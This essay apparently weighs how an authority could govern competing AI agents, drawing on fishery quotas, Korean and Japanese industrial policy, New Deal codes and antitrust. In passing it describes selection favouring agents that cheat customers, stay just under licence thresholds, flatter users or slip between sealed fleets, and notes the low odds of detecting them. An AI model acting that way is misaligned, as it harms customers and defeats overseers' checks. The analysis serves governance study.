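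A regulator could, in principle, do the same with sealed fleets of AI agents. It would forbid copying between fleets, judge each fleet by its results and let only the good ones seed new fleets. It wouldn't have to identify individual bad agents. But it would have to act often. In the two-type model, a fleet that starts with equal numbers of A and B becomes 61% A after 10 rounds and 91% A after 50. By then, few fleets would have enough B left to be worth choosing. A single leak between fleets could also undermine the scheme, because an agent that can move to another fleet no longer depends on the success of its own. The method is also wasteful, since the experimenters threw away half their communities every two days.

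Rainey expects that outside control could eventually become unnecessary. If groups compete for long enough, selection should favour cells that keep the group in balance by themselves. He cites a mathematical model in which the two types evolved interactions that kept the right mixture after the scaffold was gone. In other laboratory experiments, bacteria evolved a life cycle that alternated between cells that form mats and cells that disperse to found new ones. In his 2026 article, he adds that mutants that exploit a group can take on the dispersing role, so a cheat can become something like a germ line. The red and green bacteria did not get that far in 35 cycles.

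He is much more doubtful that groups of people could make this change. Individuals would gain too much by breaking burdensome rules, so somebody would have to enforce the rules from outside indefinitely. Fleets of identical agents might be more like cells in this respect, but agents that learn different things and work for different owners would have more to compete over.

Scaffolding also creates competition among the groups. Rainey (2026) considers businesses, which compete but don't normally reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system into new companies that closely resembled the first. Markets would then select among lineages of companies, and Rainey thinks markets would probably favour lineages whose human employees did what the AI system told them.

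## What have fishery quotas achieved?

Fishery quotas are closer to what a regulator of AI agents would attempt than the controls that keep a body's cells in check, because people designed the quotas. Fishing boats don't reproduce, but the rules they follow can affect how fish evolve.

### The race to fish

A fisher who leaves a fish in the sea to grow usually leaves it for a competitor, so fishers without rules tend to keep fishing even after the stock has begun to shrink. The obvious remedy is a total allowable catch. Scientists estimate how much the stock can lose in a year, and the regulator closes the season once the fleet has landed that amount.

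A limit on the total catch can protect the fish, but it doesn't stop boats from racing to catch them. Suppose ten boats share a limit of 100 tonnes and each lands one tonne a day. The season lasts ten days, and each boat gets ten tonnes. Then one owner buys a bigger engine and lands two tonnes a day. The fleet now reaches the limit in about nine days, with about 18 tonnes for that owner and nine for each of the others. So the others buy bigger engines too. The season shrinks to five days, and each boat gets ten tonnes again, but every owner now has a bigger engine to pay for. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, note that a total limit can even make racing worse. Boats land their fish all at once, much of it ends up frozen or canned at a low price, and crews take more risks at sea.

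An individual transferable quota gives each fisher a share of the total allowed catch, say 10%, to take at any time in the season or sell to someone else. A bigger engine no longer lets a fisher catch more. The businesses that earn the most and expand are now those that keep costs low and land fish when the price is high, instead of those with fast boats. Quotas therefore redirect selection among fishing businesses more than they weaken it.

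### Halibut off Alaska

*Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program* (Pautzke and Oliver, 1997) reports that the halibut season off Kodiak lasted about 150 days in 1970. By 1990 Alaska's halibut fishery had only three or four openings of a day or two each, although the stock was in good shape. Boats went out whatever the weather, and the gear that crews lost in 1990 killed almost two million pounds of halibut.

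The council that manages these fisheries took 14 years to get from its first discussions to a working quota. Federal rules required long public consultation, and fishers could guess that a record of past catches would entitle them to something valuable, so speculators bought into the fishery. The number of boat owners rose from 2,479 in 1985 to 3,883 in 1990, though some of the new owners would probably have joined anyway.

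Quotas began in 1995. NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024) lists a season of eight months that year, from 15 March to 15 November, and one of almost nine months in 2024. Fishers used the extra time, as the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) shows:

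| Alaska halibut | 1992–94 average | Under quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Days with fishing, as a share of the most the rules could allow | 1% | 68–81% (1995–2014) |
| Active boats | 3,350 | 2,060 in 1995; 920 in 2014 |
| Total catch limit (million pounds) | 47.1 | 59.0 in 2003; 16.0 in 2014 |
| Landings (million pounds) | 48.2 | Below the limit every year |
| Share of the catch sold fresh | 20% | 48% (1995–2014 average) |

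In the decade before quotas, lost gear killed between 0.77 and 3.27 million pounds of halibut a year. Afterwards it never killed more than 0.28 million pounds in a year.

Less encouragingly, managers cut the catch limit by almost three quarters between 2003 and 2014 as halibut became scarcer. Biologists found no direct link between the quota programme and the size of the stock, so quotas probably didn't cause the decline, but they didn't prevent it either. Quotas ended the race and kept the fleet within its limit, but biologists still had to choose the right limit.

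Enforcement moved from the fishing grounds to the docks. Under the original plan, federal agents would log every landing at 16 main ports and spot-check landings at other ports. Boats had to radio ahead before landing, and a system like a debit card subtracted each catch from the owner's quota. If owners went slightly over, the excess was deducted from their quota the next year. The fishers now pay for the programme through a fee, which in 2015 reached its legal maximum of 3% of the value of the catch.

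### Do quotas work elsewhere?

To test whether quotas slow the race to fish in general, Birkenbach and colleagues matched 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares (quotas for individuals or groups) with 39 similar ones that hadn't, and compared their monthly catches. On average, catch shares slowed the race. In a few fisheries the season became shorter instead, mostly in fisheries for cheaper species in places where boats catch several kinds of fish. According to *Catch shares slow the 'race to fish'* (2017), a Duke University press release, fishers may hurry through the minor species to leave more time for the valuable ones. The matching makes the study good evidence, at least for the United States.

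Whether quotas save fish is harder to establish. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, studied 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its previous record. About 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed by this definition in 2003, but the rate among the 121 with transferable quotas was about half that of the rest.

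Governments might have chosen healthier fisheries for quotas, so Costello and colleagues also compared quota fisheries with others that were in the same ecosystem or caught related species. Each extra year under a quota lowered the chance of collapse by about half a percentage point, roughly cancelling the upward trend in collapses elsewhere. They estimated that only 9% of fisheries would have been in collapse in 2003 if all had switched to quotas in 1970. That estimate assumes quotas would have worked as well in countries that can barely police their waters as they did in Iceland and New Zealand.

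Nowlis and van Benthem (2012), in *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?*, object that the comparison group included fisheries with no catch limit, so some of the benefit may have come from having a limit rather than from individual shares. They also question a related finding that catches tripled in the two decades after quotas began, following an initial cut of only about 20%. In standard models, fish stocks don't grow back that much after so small a cut. Better record-keeping, which often comes with quotas, could explain the rise. If boats had reported a third of their fish before quotas and all of them afterwards, recorded catches would have tripled even if actual catches had stayed the same. The definition of collapse also relies on recorded catches, so better records could also make a fishery look less collapsed.

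Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, also found that fisheries that later adopted quotas were already on a different path from the others. They corrected for this problem in two ways, one of which used a country's quota systems for things like forests, water and pollution to predict whether it would adopt them for fish. Quotas still lowered the chance of collapse by about 7–8 percentage points on average. The benefit took a decade to appear and reached 21 points after 26 years. It was larger where owners could sell their quotas and where the law protected property well. But in the few fisheries with direct estimates of how much fish was in the water, the result was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

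Isaksen and Richter also describe a study of North American fisheries by Timothy Essington, in which quotas left the average amount of fish unchanged but made catches less erratic. This may partly explain the puzzle, since a quota could prevent an occasional disastrous year without much improving ordinary years. There is therefore strong evidence that quotas slow racing, moderately good evidence that they prevent some collapses, and weak evidence that they increase fish stocks.

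Most of the world's fisheries don't have individual quotas, and overfishing is getting worse overall. The latest assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) covers 2,665 stocks, of which 37.6% are overfished and the rest supply 72.6% of landings, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The figures in the FAO's previous review were 35.5% and 77.2%, according to World Fishing. Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that poor management is a bigger problem than illegal fishing. Tuna bring in enough money to pay for regular surveys and controls, but for a cheap fish like Senegalese sardinella the cost would be prohibitive. An authority over AI agents might face the same difficulty with cheap agents that each do a little harm.

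### False records and discarded fish

Under a quota, every fish a fisher records uses up part of a valuable allowance, so fishers can keep more of it by lying about what they caught.

The largest known case of misreported catches comes from whaling. From the late 1940s, the Soviet Union sent false figures to the International Whaling Commission, which set the catch limits. After the Soviet Union broke up, the biologist Alexey Yablokov and some former whaling scientists made the real records public. Soviet fleets had killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere but reported about 2,700. The inspectors on the ships were Soviet officials, and the crews earned bonuses for beating production targets. For more than twenty years, the commission set limits using badly wrong numbers and had no independent way to check them. The fraud largely ended after 1972, when foreign observers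 began to sail on the ships.

Discarding is more ordinary and harder to see. A fisher with a fixed quota can earn more by high-grading, which means throwing back small fish, many of which die, and filling the quota with large ones that sell for more per pound. After the Alaskan sablefish fishery got quotas, at the same time as halibut, fishers discarded more sablefish but less than half as much of other bottom-dwelling fish as before. Halibut boats have to throw back any halibut under 32 inches, and deaths among those fish rose by about 39%. Nobody knows how much high-grading of larger halibut there was, because the boats carried no observers until 2013 and the agents at the docks could count only the fish brought ashore.

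Some boats operate entirely outside the quota system, for instance by registering in a country that doesn't enforce the rules. In 2009 David Agnew and colleagues estimated the world's illegal and unreported catch at 11 to 26 million tonnes a year. For comparison, the recorded wild catch is now about 92 million tonnes.

### Who ends up with the quota?

Alaska gave free shares of its halibut quota to boat owners and leaseholders who had landed halibut at least once between 1988 and 1990, in proportion to their past catches. Crew members who owned no boat received nothing. When the Native Village of Eyak, an Alaskan tribe, asked in December 1994 what its quota was, officials replied that they had no record of a qualifying boat and that the deadline had passed in July. Since the initial allocation, newcomers have generally had to buy shares. *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and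 Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota* (2019) concludes that the programme created winners and losers, including between generations.

The council had expected quota to become concentrated among a few owners, so it restricted purchases. Nobody could buy more than 0.5% of the halibut quota in most areas, and owners of large boats couldn't buy quota meant for small ones. The number of boats still fell by nearly three quarters, but it would probably have fallen further without these rules. Analysts expected the new system to bring benefits of $30 million to $68 million a year, and thought it would have brought another $11 million to $14 million without the restrictions on boat size.

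Concentration can also make cheating easier. Carlos Rafael owned one of the largest fishing fleets in the northeastern United States and the company that bought its fish. Regulators there check a boat's report against the buyer's, but Rafael controlled both. He reported scarce species as haddock, for which he had plenty of quota, and went to prison in 2017 for falsifying records on about 780,000 pounds of fish. An AI company that runs agents in its own data centres would be in a similar position if an authority relied on the company's figures for both the agents and the data centres.

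### Rules that change the fish

A minimum size limit lets young fish grow and breed, but growing to that size puts them at risk of being caught. A fish that grows slowly stays below the limit for longer, and one that matures early can breed before reaching it. If these traits are heritable, fishing makes them more common, a process biologists call fisheries-induced evolution.

In 2002 David Conover and Stephan Munch published an experiment on Atlantic silversides, small fish that live for about a year. In each generation of six populations, they removed 90% of the fish before the rest could breed. They took the largest fish from two populations, the smallest from two, and a random selection from the other two. Taking the largest fish gave the heaviest catch at first. By the fourth generation, taking the largest gave about half as much as taking the smallest, because the surviving lines had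 evolved to grow more slowly.

The breeder's equation from the first section gives a rough idea of how fast fish can shrink. If only the smallest 10% of fish breed, the parents are about 1.75 standard deviations smaller than average. If a fifth of the variation in size is heritable, average size falls by about 0.35 standard deviations each generation. After four generations, the average fish would be smaller than about 92% of the original population.

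Real fisheries select less harshly, and the evidence from them is mixed. Esben Olsen and colleagues reported in 2004 that cod off Newfoundland and Labrador had been maturing younger and smaller for years before the stock collapsed, a pattern that fits evolution. But in 2021, Malin Pinsky and colleagues compared cod DNA from before and after decades of heavy fishing and found no sign of large genetic changes, though their comparison could have missed many small ones. For AI agents, the closest equivalent of a size limit is a threshold above which a licence is required, which would favour agents that stay just below it.

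### Fisheries that govern themselves

Some fishers manage without a regulator. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described several such groups in *Governing the Commons* (1990). At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. Their cooperative drew up a list of named sites, far enough apart that one net wouldn't block the next. Every September the fishers draw lots for a starting site, and each day they all move one site along, so everyone gets a turn at the good places. Cheating is easy to catch, because whoever has the right to a good site that day will turn up early and find the intruder.

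Ostrom compared cases that had lasted with others that had failed, and found eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the users can take part in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor use of the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
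- Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious violations.
- Users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- In large systems, small groups run local matters within larger ones.

In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of such arrangements and found that the evidence mostly supported these conditions. But Ostrom's cases were small, and overuse usually harmed the users themselves.

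Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, makes a theoretical proposal for similar rules in companies that use AI agents. He uses the Price equation to separate selection within groups, which can favour selfish strategies, from selection between groups, which often favours cooperation. Rules such as graduated penalties would change the balance between the two. The conditions would be easier to meet inside a company than among everyone who runs agents. The few developers of the largest models know who the others are and might be able to watch one another. But anyone can download open-weight models anonymously, so the first condition fails for those users. The fishers at Alanya also had a strong reason to want order, because crowding ruined their own catches, whereas people whose agents harm only strangers have little reason to want it.

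### A quota on copies

A quota for AI agents could count either computing power or running copies. Computing power is the closer parallel to fish, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and the data centres that hold most of them could be the equivalent of Alaska's 16 ports. Each operator might hold a percentage of a national total, measured in hours of chip time, and use it or sell it.

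Giving each operator a share of the total number of agents would prevent one kind of race. If the authority set only a shared cap and let operators fill the places first come, first served, operators would start copies they didn't need yet, just to hold places.

Like any cap for each operator, quotas leave selection among the agents in place, and they may well strengthen it. Suppose an operator has two types of agent that each cost $5 a day to run, and one earns $11 a day while the other earns $10. Without a quota, both are profitable, and the operator can run as many of each as customers want. With a quota of 1,000 places, every $10 agent takes a place that an $11 agent could fill. If there is enough demand for the better earner, the operator will delete the other type entirely, much as fishers under a quota discard less valuable fish to leave room for more valuable ones, a practice called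 high-grading. This selection would help if the $11 agent earned more by doing better work, but do harm if it earned more by cheating customers.

The unit a quota limits affects which agents win. A quota on computing power rewards agents that earn a lot with little computation. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, a charge on output had a similar effect and produced agents that were brief and usually wrong. A quota on copies would reward getting the most work out of each copy, so operators would run fewer but larger agents.

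Counting everything in a single unit also obscures important differences. The whaling commission once set its Antarctic limit in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. Fleets could fill the total with any mixture, so the limit did not specifically protect blue whales, which were the most valuable and became very rare. A single limit for all agents would give just as little protection against a dangerous but profitable type, and separate limits would again require telling the types apart.

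Fishery managers can at least ask how many fish a stock can lose each year and still recover. There is no comparable natural basis for choosing the number of AI agents, so any limit would be a political choice. It would also need constant revision. If the computing power needed to run an equally capable agent halved every year, a fixed limit on computing would allow eight times as many agents after three years.

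A fishing quota also becomes more valuable when the stock recovers, which gives its owners a reason to support careful limits and report cheats. A quota for agents would become more valuable when places were scarce, whether or not the agents behaved well. An authority could try to tie the quota's value to the agents' behaviour by cutting everyone's allowance after a year with many serious incidents. Operators would then have a reason to watch their competitors, but also a reason to hide their own incidents, as the Soviet fleets hid their whale catches.

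Small users would be a problem too. Tourists on charter boats fished for halibut outside the quota system. In southeast Alaska they caught more than their guideline in most years between 2003 and 2010, until regulators limited each angler to one fairly small fish a day. Household devices that can run small models would pose a similar problem. Each can do very little, but there are a great many of them, and they don't have to pass through a checkpoint like the ports where fishing boats land their catch.

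The riskiest time might be before the quota starts. If an authority announced that it would allocate shares according to past use, operators would have an incentive to start as many copies as they could, much as speculators bought halibut boats. The authority could avoid this by basing shares on use before the announcement, or by auctioning them. An auction would also raise money for inspections, but it would favour the companies with the most to spend.

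## What happens when governments shield industries from competition?

A fishing quota changes what it takes for a fishing business to succeed, but competition still determines which businesses survive. Governments often go further and interfere with selection among firms by keeping particular firms or whole industries alive. Economists call this industrial policy when the aim is to change what an economy produces.

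To judge whether a central authority could shield AI agents from competition, it helps to know whether protecting industries weakened competition or only changed its form, whether governments could tell good performers from bad ones, and whether they could stop helping once they had started.

### Five ways to keep a firm alive

Suppose two firms make the same machine part. Firm A can make one for $9 and firm B for $10, and the market price is $9.50. B loses 50 cents on every part and will eventually close. A government could save it in several ways:

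- **A subsidy** of $1 a part turns B's loss into a profit of 50 cents. But A gets the subsidy too and can now afford to charge less. If the price falls to $8.50, B is losing 50 cents a part again.
- **Protection**, such as a tariff on foreign parts, might raise the price at home to $10.50. Both firms then make money, unless A cuts its price to win B's customers.
- **Directed credit** means that banks lend on easy terms to firms the government favours. B can borrow to cover its losses and survive for as long as the loans continue.
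- **Entry limits** do nothing about the contest between A and B, but they keep out a firm C that could make the part for $8.
- **A sanctioned cartel** lets the firms agree on a minimum price of, say, $11 and on how much each may produce. A can no longer use its lower costs to take B's customers.

An equal subsidy therefore changes selection between A and B very little, like the equal tax on all agents in an earlier example. The cartel weakens selection most, but firms in a cartel can still compete in other ways. Until 1978, a US agency set airline fares and kept new airlines off most major routes. The airlines competed by flying more often, which left their planes emptier, and by offering better service, such as the piano bars American Airlines put in some of its jumbo jets.

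Firms can also compete for the government's help. *PE of Structural Change* (2026) points out that those who gain most from a policy are the most likely to organize to support it, as American construction companies do for new roads. It makes sense for a firm to hire a lobbyist instead of an engineer if the lobbyist can bring in more money.

### South Korea's heavy industries

In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry and a hostile neighbour, so in 1973 President Park Chung-hee began a drive to build up steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Foreign lenders had been sceptical. The World Bank had blocked an earlier steel mill, arguing that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel and would do better to import it and make other things.

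*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) describes cheap credit as the drive's main tool. Government-backed "policy loans" made up half of all domestic lending, at interest rates about five percentage points below normal. The chosen industries also got tax breaks and could import materials duty-free, but they got little extra protection from foreign competitors.

Lane compared how the chosen industries and the rest of Korean manufacturing changed after 1972. Output in the chosen industries grew 128% more and output per worker 17% more, and this wasn't because the other industries shrank. Industries that bought the new steel and chemicals also grew. The gains lasted into the 1980s, after the support had ended, and the full effect on exports appeared only then, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of the benefit. The study shows that the policy changed Korean industry, but Lane doesn't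 count what it cost, so we can't tell from the study whether it was worth the money.

The economist Alice Amsden and others credited Korea's success to a bargain in which firms had to meet export targets in return for support. Exports are a good test of a firm, because foreign customers have no reason to buy bad steel to please the Korean government. Under the drive's national export targets, heavy industries were supposed to supply half of all manufacturing exports, and they passed that mark by 1983. But Lane's evidence is about whole industries, so it can't show how strictly the government treated individual firms that missed their targets.

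Evidence from individual factories is less favourable. In *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, Kim, Lee and Shin (2021) studied total factor productivity, or how much a plant produces from its combined labour and capital. The average plant in the chosen industries and regions improved more than plants elsewhere. But the productivity of those industries as a whole did not improve more, because too much of the money and labour went to the wrong plants.

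An industry's average productivity can fall even when every plant improves, if resources shift to the weaker plants. Suppose one plant makes 12 units from a given amount of labour and capital, another makes 8, and each has half the industry's resources. The average is 10. If both plants improve by 10%, to 13.2 and 8.8, but the weaker one ends up with three quarters of the resources, the average falls to 9.9.

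Kim and his co-authors calculate that productivity in the chosen industries would have been 40% higher in 1980 if this misallocation had not worsened relative to other industries. Between 1968 and 1978, the top tenth of plants increased their share of value added (sales minus the cost of materials) in those industries from 65% to 93%, while the share elsewhere stayed at about 82%. This fits the rise of the chaebols, large family-run business groups that used profits from one business to support another. The Korean state was therefore good at picking industries but much worse at getting resources to the best plants within them.

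Korea withdrew its support because President Park was assassinated in October 1979 and the next government wanted a different economy. The misallocation then eased, though it stayed above its earlier level. It is hard to say how long the support would have lasted otherwise.

### America's industry codes

In 1933 the United States tried something close to a cartel for the whole economy. President Franklin Roosevelt believed too much competition had worsened the Great Depression by driving down prices and wages. The National Industrial Recovery Act let each industry write a "code of fair competition". If the firms raised wages and accepted collective bargaining, the government suspended antitrust law for them.

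By 1934, New Deal codes covered more than 500 industries and nearly 80% of private jobs outside farming (Cole and Ohanian 2004, *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*). Most codes restricted competition, usually with a minimum price and sometimes with limits on output or new equipment. Some required a firm to announce a planned price cut and then wait, so that its competitors had time to persuade it not to go ahead.

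Wages and prices rose in the industries that these policies covered but not in the others, which is good evidence that price competition weakened. The effect on the economy as a whole is harder to establish. Output per adult was 39% below its long-run trend in 1933 and still 27% below it in 1939. Cole and Ohanian modeled the economy with and without the policies and concluded that the policies explain about 60% of the shortfall. That figure includes the effects of higher wages and of a 1935 law that strengthened unions, so it overstates the effect of weaker competition alone. Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2012 that the codes instead helped the recovery, because people who expected prices to rise had a reason to spend sooner.

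The codes did little to distinguish good firms from bad ones. A minimum price protects every firm in the industry, including those that deserve to fail.

Ending the policy didn't restore competition either. The Supreme Court struck down the act in May 1935, but steel firms kept using a pricing system from their code that made it easy to charge identical prices. Over the following year, Interior Secretary Harold Ickes received identical bids from them 257 times. Their price was so far above the foreign price that he ordered German steel instead. The steel firms' trade association and the steelworkers' union then pressured Roosevelt, who cancelled the order.

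### Japan's zombie firms

Japanese share prices fell by about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak, commercial land later lost about half its value, and many firms could no longer repay their loans. Nobody had announced a plan to protect failing companies, but banks kept lending to them. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) explain why in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*.

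A bank that classified a loan as "at risk" usually had to set aside 70% of the loan's value. If the bank gave the borrower easier terms instead, it had to set aside at most 15%. Many banks were close to the minimum capital that international rules required, so they chose the easier terms. The government urged them to lend more to smaller firms because it didn't want a credit shortage.

Caballero and his colleagues identified the "zombies", the firms that depended on such help, by working out the lowest interest that even an excellent borrower could expect to pay. A firm that paid less was probably getting a subsidy. They ignored profits when sorting the firms, because otherwise industries full of zombies would have looked weak by definition. By the early 2000s, about 30% of the listed firms they studied were zombies, and they held about 15% of the assets.

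Zombie firms hurt healthy firms by holding on to workers and customers. They kept prices low and wages high, so a better firm had less to gain from expanding or entering the market. Healthy firms invested less and hired fewer people where zombies were common. Depending on the industry, investment was 4% to 36% a year lower than it would have been if the share of zombies had stayed at its historical average. These figures are rough extrapolations. Some zombies were also probably worth saving, because they were sound businesses with too much debt.

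In many industries, selection seems to have favored less productive firms. Caballero and colleagues cite two studies which found that the firms that closed had been more productive than the ones that stayed open. Cheap credit had slowed the removal of weak firms and even helped them outlast better ones.

Japan's banks were in a good position to know which borrowers were failing, but admitting it would have cost them money. Regulators had similar reasons to ignore the problem, and as late as 2002 the country's financial regulator maintained that the banks had enough capital. These incentives, more than a lack of information, kept the support going for about a decade.

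### China's campaign against price wars

In China, "involution" has come to mean competition in which firms keep cutting prices and nobody gains. In mid-2025 the country's leaders called for an end to "disorderly" price-cutting. A revised law on unfair competition, which took effect that October, bars online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost.

Enforcing such a ban requires knowing what a product costs to make. Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) reports that two government agencies published rules for working this out in September 2026. Under these rules, regulators should use the firm's own cost. If they can't calculate it, they may use the industry average, with some allowance below it.

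The choice between these two costs matters a lot for selection. Suppose the average cost is ¥100, the allowance is 10%, and an efficient firm can make the product for ¥80. Under a rule based on its own cost, the firm can charge ¥85 and take customers from less efficient competitors. The rule prevents only contests in which firms sell at a loss and the one with the most cash wins. Under a rule based on the average cost, the firm can't charge less than ¥90, which protects its less efficient competitors. A firm's own cost is therefore the better basis, but the firm can disguise it in its accounts.

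The authorities want firms to compete on quality instead. *如何整治“内卷式”竞争* (2026), a report on the Chinese state news site 中国网, says that regulators had handled 29,000 cases of shoddy low-price goods by the end of August and plan to check suspiciously cheap products more often. They also want trade associations to draw up standards for calculating costs. The associations could contribute useful expertise, but the work also gives competitors a reason to discuss their costs, which is how some of the American codes arrived at minimum prices. Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026) reports that the regulator intends to tighten antitrust enforcement at the same time.

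As of late 2026, there is little sign that the campaign has solved the problem. A Chinese official told Xinhua that the campaign was showing results but that irrational competition was still prominent in some industries. Factory-gate prices rose by 0.4% in August after falling by 0.7% in July. One month is weak evidence, though, and the statistics bureau attributed the rise partly to stronger demand.

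Critics think the campaign treats a symptom. Sorensen writes in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* that China is on track to make five to eight times as many solar panels as it is likely to need at home, and that many solar companies are failing. In CKGSB Knowledge's *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem*, Li Wei argues that the deeper problem is weak domestic demand. If that is right, a minimum price would leave firms with unsold goods, and they would have to compete for the remaining customers in other ways, such as secret discounts or free extras.

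### Can better design answer the objections?

Economists who favour industrial policy accept that governments often back failures, but don't think this is a decisive argument against it. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, compare it to investing, where a fund that never lost money would be taking too few risks. The US government guaranteed loans to both Solyndra, a solar company that failed, and Tesla. In their view, a government doesn't have to be good at picking winners so long as it can "let losers go". For that it needs clear benchmarks, close monitoring and an agreed way to reverse course. Reversing course is evidently difficult, since the government kept backing Solyndra long after its prospects had become hopeless.

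They also explain why older studies made industrial policy look worse than it was. Those studies found that the industries that got the most support tended to perform worst. But a government that sensibly helped the industries with the biggest problems would produce the same pattern, just as the patients who get the most treatment tend to be the sickest.

Newer studies look for cases where industries got help for reasons unrelated to their performance. When war cut off British goods between 1806 and 1813, the French regions best shielded from British competition built more mechanized cotton mills, and they kept their lead after trade resumed. Protection also helped North American shipbuilders switch from wood to metal in the late nineteenth century, but there is little sign that they became competitive in world markets.

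Research on China suggests that the type of government help matters. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that subsidies and tax holidays raised productivity when they went to industries with more competition, while tariffs and loans did not. In Chinese shipbuilding, Panle Jia Barwick and colleagues found that production and investment subsidies worked fairly well, but subsidies for starting new shipyards were wasteful. Both results fit the example of firms A and B, since a subsidy still lets the better firm win, while easy loans can keep the worse one in business.

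Short terms for officials can also make withdrawal easier. DARPA, the US defence research agency, hires programme directors from universities and industry for three years to choose projects and set milestones. A director who will soon leave has less reason to defend an old mistake than an official who expects to stay for a whole career.

This is good evidence that industrial policy can work, but weaker evidence that it usually does. Many of the new studies measure whether an industry grew, but few measure whether the growth was worth the cost. We can also learn little from chance events, such as a blockade, about what happens when politicians choose whom to help. Juhász and Lane (2024), in *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy*, argue that governments are more likely to fail when they attempt more than their institutions can manage. An agency that had to judge millions of AI agents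 could face the same problem.

### From firms to agents

The biggest difference between firms and agents is speed, since firms can't copy themselves in minutes. If type A in the two-type model is a kind of firm, each round takes a year, and A starts with one firm for every thousand of type B, there will be about 1.3 A firms per thousand B firms after six years, roughly the length of Korea's drive. If A is instead a kind of agent and each round takes a day, A will outnumber B by more than 20,000 to one after a single year. Annual reviews, which would be fairly diligent for a ministry, would therefore begin only after A had taken over.

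Korea needed more than a decade to find out how well its policy had worked, while an authority overseeing AI agents could try a rule on a few thousand of them and see the effect within weeks. It could also run copies of the same agent under different rules, which nobody can do with a steel company.

Ending support for failing agents might also be easier than ending it for failing industries. Closing a shipyard puts thousands of voters out of work, whereas deleting an agent usually doesn't. Resistance would come from owners who earn money from the agent and customers who have built their business around it. Permission to run an agent could expire automatically unless someone made a case for renewing it, so that inaction would end support instead of prolonging it.

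Japan's experience is a warning against relying on developers to report harmful agents. Like a bank with a bad loan, a developer that hosts a harmful but popular agent knows more about the problem than the regulator and loses money by disclosing it. Rules that made reporting a failing agent more expensive than patching it would encourage developers to keep patching. The authority could also create its own equivalent of zombie firms. If it reserved computing power for approved agents that few people wanted, it would raise the cost of running every other agent, including new ones that were safer.

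Limits on one kind of competition would probably push agents' owners into another, as they did with the airlines. If an authority fixed the price of an agent's work, owners might compete by making their agents more flattering or persuasive, and selection for those traits could be worse than selection for low prices.

The test of success may be the hardest part of Korea's approach for others to copy. Foreign buyers could judge Korean steel, and they did so at their own expense. No customer would judge an agent this way when it serves its owner well but harms strangers, so the authority would have to design the test itself.

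## Does antitrust law help or hinder?

Governments that shield some industries from competition usually have laws to keep the others competing, called antitrust law in the US and competition law in Europe. Merger control, break-ups and rules against exclusion preserve variety by stopping a winning firm from absorbing its rivals or shutting them out. Cartel law keeps selection among firms strong by forbidding rivals to agree to compete less.

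Antitrust law protects variety, which an authority might welcome if it feared one type of agent taking over. But the law's ban on cartels could stop AI developers from agreeing to slow down or run fewer copies. Cartels also provide evidence on how well officials detect coordination that participants want to hide.

### Stopping a winner from absorbing the field

US regulators judge a merger partly by an index of market concentration. They square each firm's percentage market share and add up the results. Four equal firms score 2,500, and if two of them merge, the score rises to 3,750. Under the 2023 guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. Ecologists use essentially the same sum to measure how much a few species dominate a habitat.

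The index measures concentration among firms, though, and different firms can run the same agents. Suppose ten companies of equal size all run agents with the same model and prompt. The companies score 1,000, well below the threshold, but their agents would score 10,000, the maximum, because they all belong to a single lineage.

Merger control also doesn't cover a firm that grows without merging. In both the United States and the EU, a company may lawfully win a whole market by offering something better, which is how type A replaces type B in the two-type model. Antitrust law applies when a dominant firm shuts others out. In 2025 a US judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but barred it from signing exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app.

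Europe has used an emergency power for the same purpose. Until January 2026, Meta let other companies' AI assistants reach people through WhatsApp. Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* (2026) reports that on 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five days. The Commission can issue such an order before deciding a case, but it had done so only once before, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Ribera (2026), who heads EU competition policy, hoped for a final decision within three years.

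Five months is very fast by antitrust standards, but it is also about how long A needs to catch up with B if agents copy themselves once a day.

### How often do authorities catch cartels?

Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that US authorities had at most a 13–17% chance of catching a price-fixing cartel in any given year. Emmanuel Combe and colleagues later estimated about 13% for the EU. Both estimates are based on how long cartels had lasted when the authorities caught them. Undetected cartels were probably better at hiding, so the true rate may be lower.

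If a cartel has a 15% chance of being caught each year, it has about an even chance of surviving for four years. If an authority had the same annual chance of spotting a harmful type of agent, A, and agents copied themselves daily, it would have only about a 6% chance of noticing A before A became as common as B. A low detection rate also means penalties have to be large. A cartel that earns an extra $10 million a year would collect about $67 million on average before it was caught, so a $50 million fine would still leave it with a profit.

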